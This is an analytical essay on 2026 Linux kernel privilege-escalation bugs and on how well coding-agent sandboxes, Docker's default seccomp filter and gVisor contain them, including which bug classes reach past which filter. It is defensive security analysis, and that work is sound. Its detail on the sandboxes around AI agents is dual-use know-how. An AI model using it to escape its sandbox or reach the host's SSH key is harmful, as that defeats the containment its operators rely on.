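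Fragnesia followed on 13 May. Its discoverer, William Bowling of the V12 team, described it as a separate bug in the same IPsec code, in a disclosure relayed by James (2026) in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. According to Kim's analysis, which Solar Designer (2026) posted for him the same day under the same title, the 5 May patch for Dirty Frag's IPsec bug had accidentally made Fragnesia exploitable. Only kernels with that patch were therefore vulnerable, and the exposure had lasted about nine days. Fragnesia generally needs permission to create user namespaces, so restricting them helps protect against it. Disabling the modules involved in Dirty Frag also blocks it (Infosecurity Magazine, *New Fragnesia Flaw Hands Linux Local Users Root Access*).

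Red Hat counted four major privilege escalations in roughly 14 days, in different parts of the kernel but all based on corrupting the page cache. Removing AF_ALG closed one route to that kind of bug. A broader rule blocks more. With the network off, Codex refuses every socket type except Unix sockets, which would probably have stopped much of Dirty Frag as well, since its two bugs are in networking code. But the next bug may be in a part of the kernel that a sandbox has to leave open. In August the kernel's developers fixed CVE-2026-80521, a bug in Unix sockets that lets code escape a container and become root on the host. Claude Code's optional filter refuses only Unix sockets, so on paper it protects against this bug better than Codex does, the reverse of the situation with Copy Fail, though Codex also refuses several other socket calls that an exploit might need.

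### The XBOW finding

CVE-2026-72018 came from XBOW, a company that sells automated attack testing, whose AI system did most of the work of finding and confirming the bug, according to Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*. The flaw is in code that imitates an IBM mainframe device. The real hardware keeps each write inside its assigned memory, but the imitation did not check this, so a write could land elsewhere in the kernel, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail*. Few people had examined the code while it ran only on mainframes, but recent kernels made it reachable on ordinary PCs. XBOW says that human reviewers had dismissed the bug because the write looked too small to be useful, but that its own system got root access from 16 bytes.

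It requires much more access than Copy Fail. The attacker needs system-wide permission to administer the network, which ordinary accounts lack. The limited version that a program gets by creating its own user namespace should not be enough. The bug mainly threatens hosts that run containers with extra privileges, and a command in Codex's or Claude Code's default Linux sandbox should not be able to exploit it. The developers fixed it in July, and XBOW withheld the technical details.

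### Dirty COW, Dirty Pipe and Google's rewards

Copy Fail belongs to a family of bugs that goes back at least ten years. Dirty COW (CVE-2016-5195, 2016) also let an unprivileged program change a file it could only read. The attacker had to win a race by getting two operations to happen in the wrong order, and Im says this often took several attempts and sometimes crashed the machine. Dirty Pipe (CVE-2022-0847, 2022) corrupted the page cache through the kernel's pipes, which carry data between programs, and worked only on certain kernel versions from 5.8 onwards. Copy Fail needed no race, and the same exploit worked on all four distributions Theori tested. Xint Code's *Copy Fail*, the finders' website for the bug, contrasts it with a "typical" exploit that succeeds 30 to 80% of the time, but gives no source for those figures.

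A more systematic record comes from Google, which pays researchers to demonstrate working exploits against Linux. Its programme, originally kCTF, began rewarding kernel exploits in 2020 and raised the top payment from $50,000 in 2021 to about $133,000 in August 2022. Google had paid out $1.8 million by June 2023 (Google, 2023). *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) describes the lessons from these exploits. In the programme's most recent year, 60% of submissions used io_uring, the interface for queued requests that Codex disables, and io_uring accounted for about $1 million of the payments. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences used io_uring. Google restricted it in its own products and moved the kernel rewards to a successor programme, kernelCTF.

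These figures are better evidence than a list of bugs because they count exploits that worked, but they do not measure how bugs are distributed across the kernel. Researchers look where they expect to be paid, and once a few had succeeded with io_uring, others had reason to follow. Google's 2023 post gives no share for user namespaces. In one undated version of the kernelCTF rules, Google offers $21,000 for an exploit against one of its own systems, and half that if the exploit uses user namespaces or io_uring.

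Researchers were still finding bugs involving user namespaces and io_uring well after 2023. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes a kernelCTF exploit for CVE-2025-38617, a bug in network sockets that dates from 2005. The attacker gets the necessary permission through a user namespace. Exploiting CVE-2026-23111, a bug in the kernel's packet filter, also requires user namespaces. The Hacker News' *One-Character Linux Kernel Flaw Enables Local Root Access, Exploits Now Public* (2026) attributes that bug to a single wrong character. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-PVD37V09* reports a new privilege escalation bug in io_uring, which its model Claude rated as high severity, but includes no rating from the kernel's maintainers.

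A sandbox that disabled io_uring and prevented new user namespaces would still have left other routes to root. Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242) lets an unprivileged process become root through a bug in epoll, the feature that programs use to wait for activity on many files or connections at once. Security Affairs' *Bad Epoll Flaw Gives Attackers Root Access on Linux and Android* reports the researcher's claim that the exploit runs even from inside the sandbox in which Chrome processes web pages. Anthropic's Mythos model had earlier found a different bug in the same code. Mythos also found a recent race condition in the XFS file system, at the request of the security company Qualys. The model needed several rounds of prompting but also wrote a working exploit, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Yet Another Linux Kernel Vulnerability Discovered*.

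### What nearly 6,000 CVEs count

Cybernews reports that 5,976 Linux kernel CVEs had been published since the start of 2026. The figure comes from depthfirst, an AI security company that uses it to argue that containers are no longer a security boundary. The count may well be right, but it is a poor estimate of how many ways a process can escape a sandbox.

A kernel CVE number identifies a fix for a possible vulnerability. The number usually follows one to two weeks after the fix appears in a stable release, according to a post on the kernel's CVE process quoted by Qualys (2026). Nobody has to have written an exploit, or shown that one is possible, for a number to be assigned. OSV's *CVE-2026-72418* (2026), for example, describes an error that makes a firewall drop packets from valid connections. This would not help anybody escape from a sandbox, yet the error's severity score of 7.5 out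 of 10 is close to the 7.8 that OSV's *CVE-2026-72018* (2026) gives XBOW's route to root.

Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, reviewed all 481 kernel CVEs published in the first weeks of July. He concluded that in general none justified an emergency patch, although a few were urgent for particular set-ups, such as hosts that run untrusted guests with AMD's memory encryption. He assessed urgency, so some could still be exploitable. gVisor's developers keep a narrower list of high-impact kernel vulnerabilities, based on Google's bulletins for its container service, with 13 entries for 2023, 28 for 2025 and 25 so far for 2026. They publish it to advertise how many of these bugs their product stops, and it leaves out bugs that matter only outside that service. Even so, its count is closer than the CVE total to the number of bugs a sandbox designer has to worry about.

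The total can also miss exploitable bugs. Dirty Frag had a public exploit before it had a CVE number, and XBOW's bug would have looked harmless to anyone who trusted the reviewers' first judgement. The record is good evidence that someone finds a usable kernel exploit several times a year, and that AI tools now find some of them. It cannot show how likely a malicious package on a particular laptop is to carry one.

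### Patch delay and the single-user laptop

A Linux distribution has to build a kernel fix into its own kernel package before a developer can install it. In 2026, exploits often became public before distributions had done this.

| Bug | Fix in the main kernel | Public disclosure or exploit | State of the distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23111 | 5 February | First exploit in April, a second on 8 June | In June, users still had to check whether their distribution had the fix |
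| Copy Fail | 1 April | 29 April | SUSE had updates by 8 May; Ubuntu had none in Docker's post of 27 May |
| Dirty Frag | 5 May for the IPsec bug; none for RxRPC by 8 May | 7 May | Exposed at disclosure |
| Fragnesia | Proposed on 13 May | 13 May | Several shipped their own fix before the main kernel did |
| CVE-2026-80521 | 6 August | 22 September | Ubuntu had shipped no fix by 23 September |

Sources disagree about how ready Linux distributions were for Copy Fail. Xint Code, which found the bug, says it held the exploit back for a month and that "the major builds are out". Docker says many distributions had no patch at disclosure, and that for several days updating its engine was the only way to reduce the risk without rebuilding the kernel. Docker has an interest in presenting its updates as protection, and it overlooks the option of disabling the module, which Xint Code had published.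 But Docker names particular distributions, which Xint Code's statement does not do. Schaumann (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, brought the bug to oss-security, a mailing list for open-source vulnerabilities, only on the day of disclosure, after seeing it "making the rounds".

The last row is the worst for a careful user, because even someone who installed every Ubuntu update on the day it came out was still vulnerable. The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports that the security company depthfirst released exploit code for Ubuntu 26.04 nearly seven weeks after the fix had gone into the main kernel. Automatic updates also leave the old kernel running until the machine restarts, unless the distribution offers live patches, and many people rarely restart their laptops.

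Prompt patching still removes most of the danger from old exploits. A package that carries the Dirty Pipe exploit will fail on a current kernel, and one that carries Copy Fail will fail once the distribution's fix is running. An attacker therefore has to reach the laptop in the weeks between an exploit's publication and the patch, or use a bug that nobody else knows about.

The researchers who found Copy Fail called it "far less urgent" on a single-user laptop than on a shared server, because the laptop has no second user to attack and the bug does not let anyone in from outside. They put agent sandboxes in their highest risk group, listing them among cloud services that run other people's code. Bugcrowd, which runs bug-reporting programmes for companies, also gives AI code-execution sandboxes its highest priority. A laptop with a coding agent resembles both cases, because it has one owner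 but runs packages and commands that strangers may have written.

Codex and Claude Code leave the SSH key readable by default, so such a package would need a kernel exploit mainly to get past the network rules.

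## Docker's default container and the claim that containers are not a security boundary

A developer on Linux who wants more protection than the rules built into Codex or Claude Code can run the whole agent in a Docker container. The container still uses the laptop's kernel, but its programs can access only the files in the container's image and the folders the developer shares with it. Docker also blocks more system calls than either agent's own filter. Many engineers still say that containers are not a security boundary. Whether they are right depends partly on how much of the kernel Docker's default seccomp filter blocks access to, which is hard to measure.

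### What the default filter blocks

Docker's filter works the opposite way from Codex's, blocking every system call except those on a long list. If a new kernel version adds a call, Docker's containers cannot use it until somebody puts it on the list.

Docker says in its documentation that the filter disables "around 44 system calls out of 300+" and calls it "moderately protective". Docker (2015) published the page with an early version of the feature, and the page's edit history shows that the sentence dates from February 2016. Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017) used the same count in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*.

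Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked the list of allowed system calls in Docker 29.5.2 on 30 May 2026 and found 361 that Docker allows unconditionally. They counted 426 names when they included calls that Docker allows only with certain privileges, kernel versions or processors. Subtracting either number from the roughly 340 calls on an ordinary PC would not show how many Docker blocks, because the list covers several kinds of processor and includes calls that only 32-bit programs use.

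Linux divides the administrator's powers into capabilities, such as the power to set the clock, and Docker gives a container only some of them. More than half of the 55 entries in Docker's table of significant blocked calls cover calls that would fail, at least in part, even without Docker's system call filter, because the container lacks a capability they need. The filter still helps a little with these calls, since it rejects them before the kernel runs any of the code behind them, including the capability check.

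| Blocked calls | What they do | Other default limit |
|---|---|---|
| `mount`, `reboot`, `swapon`, `init_module` | Administer the machine | Missing capability |
| `process_vm_readv`, `process_vm_writev` | Read or change another process's memory | Missing capability |
| `unshare`, and `clone` with namespace options | Create namespaces | Missing capability, except for user namespaces |
| `socket` for AF_ALG | Reaches the kernel's encryption code | AppArmor or SELinux, if the host enforces one |
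| `add_key`, `keyctl`, `request_key` | Use the kernel's key store, which has no separate view for each container | None listed |
| `io_uring_setup`, `io_uring_enter`, `io_uring_register` | Queue requests for the kernel | None listed |
| `userfaultfd`, `perf_event_open` | Handle memory faults; profile running programs | None listed |

Docker's filter matters most in the rows of the list where no other control applies, and in the exception for user namespaces. Unlike Codex's filter, it stops a command from creating a user namespace. Fragnesia and the packet-filter bug CVE-2026-23111 both generally need a new user namespace, so Docker's filter should have made them unreachable, although this is inferred from the list and not from a test.

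The table in the documentation does not always match how a given version behaves. It still lists `socketcall` as blocked, but Docker allowed that call again in version 29.4.3.

### Half the calls and most of the bugs

By the simplest measure, the number of system calls it allows, Docker's default filter is very loose. Wan and colleagues ran automatic tests on eight containers, recorded every system call they made, and built a filter for each that allowed only those calls. These filters allowed between 66 and 105 calls. Popular containers used less than 34% of the calls that Docker permitted. A container that only prints a greeting needed 24 calls, 22 of them for Docker's own start-up program.

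The list of recorded calls for these filters stopped growing within two minutes, none of the containers' core functions failed under the new filters, and the containers slowed down by 0.6 to 2.14%. But Wan and colleagues acknowledge that testing records only the calls a program has made so far, and a legitimate call that the tests missed will fail later. That risk is tolerable for a web server that does the same few things every day, but tests for a coding agent would have to cover every compiler, test suite and installation script it might run.

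A shorter list of allowed system calls is also not necessarily safer. Suppose a kernel has 300 system calls and ten exploitable bugs, and a filter blocks 150 of the calls. If the blocked calls are obsolete and few programs use them, perhaps only two of the bugs can be reached through them. The other eight can be reached through the file, memory and process calls that every build needs. The filter then halves the number of calls but blocks access to only a fifth of the bugs, and it does not stop an attacker whose exploit uses an allowed call, such as the one that waits for activity on open files.

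Even if the bugs are spread evenly, a filter helps more against malware that reuses one published exploit than against an attacker who can choose among several. If the filter blocks each bug with a probability of one half, it stops a package that carries a single exploit half the time. An attacker with five independent exploits fails only if the filter blocks all five, and the probability of that is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

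Blocking a few system calls can also close a common route of attack. The three io_uring calls are about 1% of the system calls on a PC, but 60% of the submissions in one year of Google's reward programme used io_uring. Docker closed that route by blocking the three calls, which hardly changed the number of calls it allows.

### What a filter cannot see

Some system calls do many jobs. `ioctl`, for example, sends a command to a device, and each kernel driver defines its own commands. Docker can't simply block it, because ordinary programs use it for things like finding the terminal's width. A seccomp filter can check the command's number but not which device the command is for, and the same number may mean something different to another driver.

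Protection against driver bugs therefore has to come from elsewhere. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tried ten standard `ioctl` commands on the device files inside several sandboxes. In the sandbox that used ordinary containers, they could not open 21 of the 25 devices they sampled, which they attribute to the container's device rules. Seccomp did not block these devices, since that product did not apply a seccomp filter.

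io_uring is a harder case, because a filter cannot inspect the requests in its queue. Docker blocks all three of its calls, citing vulnerabilities that let code break out of containers.

A filter also cannot follow a pointer to the data a system call will use. This restriction prevents a program from putting harmless data in memory, waiting for the filter to approve it, and replacing it before the kernel reads it.

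Docker's developers overlooked this restriction in 2016, when Cormack wrote rules for `socketcall` that compared one of its arguments with the number of each permitted socket type. The argument is a memory address, so the comparison was meaningless. When Cormack withdrew the rules, he advised anyone who wanted to block the obsolete socket types to block all 32-bit calls. This works for people who run no 32-bit programs, but Docker's experience in 2026 suggests that a fair number of people do run them. When Docker blocked `socketcall` to contain Copy Fail, it found that it had also denied the call to older C libraries, every 32-bit program written in Go, and the Windows compatibility program Wine.

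### Reachable code and executed code

Since system calls differ so much in size, another approach is to measure the kernel code behind them. A researcher can follow every path through the source code from the permitted calls to find the functions that could run. This usually overestimates the reachable code because it includes paths that no real input takes, a limitation Wan and colleagues point out for programs in general. Even a filter that halves the reachable code may leave a bug in the code that remains.

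Andronchik and Lokhmakov use a coarser test of the same kind. They chose 14 kernel features, each linked to a family of past exploits, and checked which of them code inside a sandbox could reach. The test can show, for instance, that a sandbox blocks io_uring but not user namespaces, which a count of calls would hide. They stress that a reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, because reaching it only means that the kernel passed the request to the relevant code. Because they chose features with past exploits, the test also can't include one in which nobody has yet found a bug.

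*Measuring container security* (Edge, 2018) reports a talk on the "attack profile" in which James Bottomley, a kernel developer then at IBM, proposed measuring the code that actually runs. Bottomley assumed that bugs are spread evenly through the kernel, which would make the amount of shared code a program runs a rough measure of its risk. His team used Ftrace, the kernel's tracing tool, to record which kernel functions were called while Node.js, Redis and the Python server Tornado ran in a container. They then ran the same programs in Kata Containers, which puts each container in a virtual machine, and recorded the functions called in the host's kernel.

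Docker's containers used only about 10 to 30% more kernel functions in all three tests. Bottomley concluded that hypervisor companies had greatly exaggerated the difference. He also said that IBM, which had offered containers without a hypervisor in its own cloud, had not seen the many extra attacks that its competitors' claims implied.

The result doesn't show that the two are nearly equal in security. All three programs were well behaved, whereas an attacker deliberately calls functions that a web server never uses. Bottomley acknowledged this and suggested using a fuzzer, a program that sends the kernel many unusual requests. He also acknowledged that some interfaces are much easier to exploit than others, which undermines the assumption that bugs are evenly spread. Two systems can use almost the same number of functions while only one lets the attacker choose their arguments.

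IBM also had an interest in the result, since Bottomley's group was developing Nabla, a rival container design that did best on this measure. He said openly that he had wanted to claim Nabla was more secure than a hypervisor because that would get press attention. One reader of Edge's report complained that the metric existed to make IBM's product look good.

Part of his argument was that cloud providers like virtual machines because each customer has to maintain their own kernel, which leaves the provider responsible only for the thin layer underneath. On a laptop, a developer who runs an agent in a virtual machine is both the provider and the customer. They gain a second barrier but also have a second kernel to update.

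### Trying old exploits

A more direct test is to run real exploits inside a container and see which succeed. In *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security*, Lin, Lei and colleagues (2018) collected 223 exploits that work on container platforms, sorted them into categories, and tested 88 typical ones. Of these, 50 (56.82%) succeeded from inside a container.

The container stopped about 43% of the attacks in the sample, which is useful but far less than anyone would expect of a boundary meant for hostile code. The 57% that succeeded shows how containers fare against a particular collection of exploits, not the chance of an escape. Lin and colleagues counted all attacks that worked from inside a container, including those that did not take over the host. The exploits had also already been published, so an up-to-date kernel would have defeated many of them without any container.

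Docker's filter has also changed since 2018, most visibly by blocking io_uring and AF_ALG. Docker blocked AF_ALG only after researchers had published an exploit, which illustrates a general weakness of testing filters with old exploits. A filter's developers can block all the known exploits, and the filter will then get a perfect score whether or not it would stop an exploit of the next bug.

Later work found escapes that hardly depend on the kernel's attack surface. *Towards Improving Container Security* examines 59 CVEs in 11 container runtimes, the programs that set up a container's limits and start it. Nine public exploits, affecting five of the runtimes, let code escape to the host. In all nine, the runtime had accidentally exposed a host resource to the container. Blocking more system calls would be a poor defence, because code in the container can use the exposed resource through calls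 that every program needs.

That study lists three causes of escapes: kernel bugs, runtime bugs and badly configured containers. Counting calls or kernel functions measures exposure only to kernel bugs. A container with an excellent filter is still easy to escape if its owner has shared the host's root folder with it.

### Where the claim comes from

In 2014, when Docker was still new, Red Hat security engineer Daniel Walsh warned Docker users not to assume that a container would confine malicious code. In *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers*, a paper for the security company NCC Group, Grattafiori (2016) wrote that containers will always be "fundamentally less secure than hardware-level virtualization", which is itself less secure than separate physical machines. But he added that "such security absolutes should offer little discouragement", and recommended containers as an easy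 way to reduce attack surface.

People who repeat the claim tend to leave out that second half, and they do not all mean the same thing by the first half.

Some people who say containers are not a security boundary mean that nobody designed them for security. Help Net Security's *Containers are just processes*, a 2025 opinion article, argues that namespaces only partition the kernel's resources and that developers have mistaken a convenience for a security barrier. This is partly true. Bottomley described Docker as essentially a system for packaging and transporting applications, and Grattafiori found that packaging and deployment were by far the most common reasons his company's clients used containers.

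This history is incomplete, though. Help Net Security itself traces containers to the web hosts of the 1990s, which had to run scripts written by their customers and adopted tools such as FreeBSD's jails to confine them. Confining those scripts was a security problem from the start. Docker's seccomp filter also exists only for security. And a developer can infer little from the original aim of namespaces about whether a 2026 container, with all its later additions, will confine the code inside it.

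Others who say containers are not a security boundary mean that no one promises to maintain the boundary. Microsoft says explicitly that it makes no such promise for Windows Server Containers. On Linux it is less clear whether anyone does, because different groups maintain the parts of a container.

*Losing the Beat*, by Li, Xu and colleagues, reports a flaw in how containers share resources. The kernel counts a container's memory use through one mechanism and separates its resources through another, namespaces. If two containers share a namespace, one can claim a large amount of memory and exit, and the other can keep using that memory without it counting against any limit. The attacker has to control both containers or persuade somebody to run a malicious image that shares a namespace with the host. The attack can exhaust or overcharge the machine, but it doesn't give access to the host's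 files.

Li and colleagues found the flaw in Docker, Podman, Pouch and Kubernetes, and the developers of all four acknowledged it. Docker's developers said that the platforms that manage large groups of containers should fix it. Red Hat, which maintains Podman, rated it a high-severity vulnerability and attributed it to the Linux kernel. Li and colleagues agreed with Red Hat and wrote a kernel patch. None of these groups said that the separation didn't matter, but their disagreement would have made it hard for a user to tell who was responsible for a fix.

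Developers of container runtimes do assign CVE numbers to escapes and fix them, as the maker of a security boundary would. But users may depend on a third party to deliver the fixes. Andronchik and Lokhmakov report that Ubuntu declined to add the fixes for three bugs from November 2025 to its package of runc, Docker's usual runtime, because the changes were too intrusive. Docker's packages included them.

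The remaining meaning is the practical one, that containers fail too often for anyone to rely on them against hostile code. It matters most to a developer choosing a sandbox, and engineers' disagreements about it are the most useful.

### Compared with what?

Google released gVisor in 2018. Its developers, describing the alternatives, claimed that writing a reliable policy for arbitrary applications was extremely difficult, if not impossible. Jessie Frazelle replied in *Containers, Security, and Echo Chambers* that she had done exactly that when she wrote Docker's default seccomp filter. Before releasing the filter, she had tested it on every Dockerfile (the file from which developers build a container) on GitHub and traced each one for permission errors, and the release broke very little.

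Her main argument is that a container has several layers of defence, so an attacker who gets through one still has to get through the others. For example, the seccomp filter, AppArmor and a missing capability each block mounting a file system. She accused large companies of repeating that containers are insecure until their staff believed it. But she also wrote that "literally nothing is secure", and she accepted that a real hypervisor is stronger than gVisor.

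The layers protect against mistakes in the rules. If Docker's developers accidentally leave `mount` off the blocked list, AppArmor and the missing capability still prevent it. The layers are much weaker against a kernel bug, because the same kernel enforces all three and one exploit can disable them together. The only remaining protection is that the filter may block the system calls an attacker needs to reach the bug. This protection is limited because Frazelle tested the filter to make sure it allowed everything developers were already doing. That is sensible for a default, but it means that compatibility determined much of what the filter leaves open.

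In *Containers Are a Security Boundary (some assembly required)* (May 2026), Debian developer Tianon Gravi calls the claim that containers are not a security boundary "technically defensible but practically sloppy". People who make the claim mean that a container is weaker than a virtual machine, but they rarely state the comparison, and their listeners conclude that there is no point in securing a container at all. Gravi agrees that containers are weaker but thinks this conclusion does not follow.

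On this view, much of the weakness comes from Docker's defaults. A virtual machine comes with its hypervisor, while a container's owner has to finish the job. Docker turns on seccomp and AppArmor but leaves other protections off:

- It doesn't set the `no_new_privs` flag, although Codex does.
- It gives every container the capability to create raw network sockets, which few applications need.
- It doesn't map the container's root user to an ordinary user on the host, so code that escapes as root may be root there too.

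Gravi recommends running the program as an ordinary user inside the container, setting the flag, dropping all capabilities, making the container's file system read-only, and never using Docker's privileged mode. The first step limits the damage even if the program never escapes, because it doesn't have root even inside the container. None of these steps requires new infrastructure.

Makers of agent sandboxes can misconfigure containers. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Daytona, a product for running AI-generated code, starts its containers in privileged mode, and they saw no seccomp filter on the container process they examined. Gravi tells people never to use this configuration, so Daytona's default is a poor basis for judging containers in general.

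Better configuration blocks whole groups of exploits, but not those that need no special privileges. Gravi acknowledges its most important limit, which is that a kernel exploit crosses a container's boundary where it would not cross a virtual machine's. On an unpatched host with an older version of Docker, the recommended settings would have stopped an attacker using Copy Fail from becoming root by running `su` in the container, but not from creating an AF_ALG socket and changing the kernel's copy of a file that the host also used. Dropping capabilities would, however, defend well against bugs like the one XBOW found, which requires the capability to administer the network.

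Gravi also mentions that Frazelle ran a public contest for years, challenging people to escape from a container under her filter, and that as far as Gravi knows nobody did. This is weak evidence. Google was paying up to $133,000 for a working kernel exploit, so a researcher who had one had little reason to use it in a contest for fun.

### The 2026 warnings

In September 2026, the security company depthfirst said that "Containers are no longer a security boundary", Cybernews reports. The words "no longer" imply that containers used to be good enough, which contradicts the older claim. The company attributes the change to AI, which has made it quick and cheap to find kernel bugs and to turn a published fix into a working exploit. Linux distributions have not sped up their delivery of fixes to match. The company advises administrators to move untrusted programs into microVMs.

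Depthfirst sells AI-based security tools, and its count of nearly 6,000 kernel CVEs since the start of the year includes possible vulnerabilities of every kind. Its argument about timing is much stronger. For example, Ubuntu was slow to fix CVE-2026-80521, which Depthfirst had found. During such a delay, an attacker only needs to copy an exploit, and Docker's filter helps only if it happens to block a system call that the exploit uses.

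It is harder to say how much AI has shortened the time an attacker needs. Depthfirst says current models can write an exploit in a single attempt. That may be true of some bugs, but Cybernews gives no success rate.

The failures of containers don't by themselves justify the advice to use virtual machines, since hypervisors have bugs too. Cybernews quotes the security engineer Ed Woodruff, who notes that one researcher found four vulnerabilities in KVM. Woodruff still considers a virtual machine the stronger barrier because the code an attacker can reach is much smaller than the Linux kernel.

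The evidence supports a narrower, practical version of the claim. A default Docker container will not reliably hold an attacker who has a working exploit for the kernel it runs on, and several times in 2026 such exploits were public before users could install a fix. That is too often to rely on a default container to separate strangers who share a server. The claim about design is half right and does little to settle the question. Runtime developers and kernel maintainers do fix escapes, contrary to the claim that nobody maintains the boundary, though they don't always agree on whose job it is.

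For a coding agent, a container does well compared with the usual alternatives, which are a process sandbox on the same kernel or no sandbox. If the developer shares only the project folder, the SSH key is absent from the container, whereas Codex and Claude Code leave it readable by default. A mistaken or injected command then has no access to the home folder, and a malicious package needs an exploit to reach it. This protection depends on what the developer shares. Mounting the home folder makes the key readable again, and mounting Docker's socket lets a command in the container start another one with access to the entire disk.

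## gVisor: a kernel that runs as an ordinary program

In a default Docker container, the laptop's own kernel handles nearly every request from an agent's commands. gVisor, which Google released in May 2018, keeps the container but uses a different kernel to handle those requests. In *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime*, Lacasse (2018) explained that more people wanted to run untrusted code, but many security experts advised against running it in containers because containers expose so much of the system. Google wanted stronger isolation than a container provides without the overhead of a virtual machine.

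Google also needed gVisor for its internal systems. Brewer writes in *gVisor* that the company adopted containers early for those systems and then had to find a way to make them more secure. Google now uses gVisor in several cloud products, so it has an interest in gVisor's reputation. Most accounts of gVisor's security come from Google or the project's developers. In October 2026, gVisor's developers announced that the project is moving to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a subsidiary of the Linux Foundation.

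### One file read

Suppose a developer on Linux runs an agent in a Docker container with gVisor, and `npm` opens the project's list of packages, which is in a host folder shared with the container. `npm` makes its usual system call, which gVisor intercepts and hands to the Sentry, the part of gVisor that acts as the kernel. The Sentry has its own versions of Linux's system calls, file systems, memory management and network code. gVisor's developers wrote them from scratch in Go, which prevents most of the memory errors common in C.

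The file is on the host, and the Sentry cannot look it up by its path because it runs in a mount namespace that contains no files. It gets access from the Gofer, a companion process with slightly more privileges. In directfs, gVisor's default mode, the Gofer gives the Sentry a handle to the shared folder, and the Sentry opens the file itself. When `npm` reads the file, the Sentry makes its own read call to the host kernel and returns the contents to `npm`.

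According to gVisor's developers, the host kernel still reads the file, but the Sentry composes the call itself and does not pass on the program's arguments. If the user turns directfs off, the Sentry's seccomp filter blocks the calls that open files, so the Gofer has to open each one for it. This limits what an attacker who has taken over the Sentry can do. An even stricter setting denies the Sentry all direct access to files, so the Gofer also does the reading and writing.

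Many system calls do not involve the host's files. If one sandboxed program reads from a pipe that another is writing to, the Sentry moves the data between them and may need the host kernel only to make a thread wait.

### Systrap and KVM

By default, gVisor intercepts system calls with a method called systrap, which uses seccomp. Codex's seccomp filter makes the kernel return an error for a forbidden call, whereas systrap has the kernel send the calling thread a signal. gVisor's *package systrap* explains that gVisor has already installed a signal handler in the process, and that the handler runs on a stack in memory shared with the Sentry. The handler passes the request to the Sentry, and the program continues once the Sentry supplies a result. The host kernel runs its code for filters and signals, but not the code for the call the program requested.

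Systrap became the default in mid-2023. It replaced a method based on `ptrace`, which switched too slowly between the program and the Sentry.

gVisor can also intercept calls with KVM. The processor's virtualization features then separate the program's memory from the Sentry's and make switching between them faster. gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes the Sentry in this mode as both the guest's operating system and its virtual machine monitor, which makes it sound like a full virtual machine. It isn't one, because it has no Linux kernel of its own and no emulated disk or network card. It takes memory from the host as it needs it, whereas a virtual machine usually reserves its share in advance. A request for a file still goes to the Sentry's Go code and from there to the same short list of host calls.

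Switching gVisor from systrap to KVM mode makes it faster on a physical machine but usually slower inside a virtual machine. KVM mode does not provide the complete guest kernel that a microVM does, and it makes the sandbox depend on the host's KVM code.

### Breaking the Sentry, then the host kernel

An attacker normally needs two bugs to escape from gVisor, one to take over the Sentry and one in the host-kernel code that the Sentry's process can still reach. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) says that gVisor is designed on the assumption that attackers will compromise the Sentry, so the host must not trust it.

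The developers try to make the Sentry hard to compromise. They keep any code that bypasses Go's memory checks in specially named files, which makes it easier to audit. They also ban C code from the Sentry, which they test continuously with a fuzzer.

An attacker who takes over the Sentry is still restricted by its seccomp filter. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 84 permitted system calls on their test machine, including those that copy and close file handles, synchronize threads, and manage timers and signals. The default configuration also permits calls that open files, because directfs needs them, but not calls that create sockets or start programs. The filter's correctness matters a great deal because, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found, the Sentry's process ran as the host's root user, though with reduced capabilities, and gVisor discards the AppArmor profile Docker would otherwise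 apply.

This design should stop Copy Fail. Under gVisor, the request for an AF_ALG socket goes to the Sentry, so the host kernel's encryption code never runs. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that Copy Fail largely does not apply to gVisor. The design should also stop Dirty Frag, as long as the sandbox uses gVisor's own network code. A user can switch to the host's network code with one option, but gVisor's developers do not count an escape through a Linux networking bug as a flaw in gVisor when that option is on.

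These arguments rest on gVisor's architecture. Andronchik and Lokhmakov chose not to run old exploits against the sandboxes they compared, because each run tests only one exploit and most combinations of exploit and sandbox would pass trivially. InfoQ (2026) reports a recommendation to run untrusted code in microVMs or gVisor after Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, but does not report a test. Google's claim about an older kernel bug, CVE-2020-14386, does concern systems in use. Brewer, writing as a Google vice-president on the company's own site, said the bug did not affect customers of the products that ran on gVisor.

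Some attacks avoid the Sentry because gVisor intercepts a program's system calls and memory faults but lets its other instructions run directly on the processor. In 2018, researchers disclosed a flaw in how kernels handled a rarely used instruction, POP SS. A program could trigger the flaw without making any particular system call. The hypervisor Xen was also vulnerable, so hardware virtualization was not a reliable defence either.

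A program cannot choose the Sentry's host calls, but it can also affect the host kernel indirectly by causing many file reads or thread waits. If those are enough to trigger a kernel bug, the attacker may not need to break the Sentry. gVisor also relies on the host's page cache for many file operations, while a virtual machine's guest kernel keeps its own. A bug like Copy Fail that an attacker could trigger through ordinary reads would therefore be more dangerous under gVisor than in a virtual machine.

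The Gofer is another weak point because it can open host files, and an error in it could expose them. Like an ordinary container, gVisor also deliberately lets programs use whatever the developer has shared, such as a project folder or Docker's socket.

### The vulnerability record

gVisor has had few published vulnerabilities. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found three in the 24 months to May 2026, none of them an escape. The only escape they list from gVisor's whole history dates from 2018, when the Sentry's filter allowed a call that renames files. releasealert.dev's *CVE History* describes two further bugs whose effects stayed inside the sandbox.

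| Vulnerability | What it allowed | Effect outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2018-16359 | Renaming files on the host; fixed in August 2018 | Escape |
| Shared-memory bug, 2018 | Overwriting the memory of programs running as root in the sandbox; fixed by November 2018 | None |
| Mount-tracking bug | Crashing the sandbox, for an attacker with root in it and permission to mount volumes; fixed by a later update | None |
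| CVE-2024-10026 | Learning a local network address and an identifier that lasts until the next restart | Information leak |
| CVE-2024-10603 | Learning information about the host | Information leak |
| CVE-2025-2713 | Reading restricted files from an unprivileged account | None |

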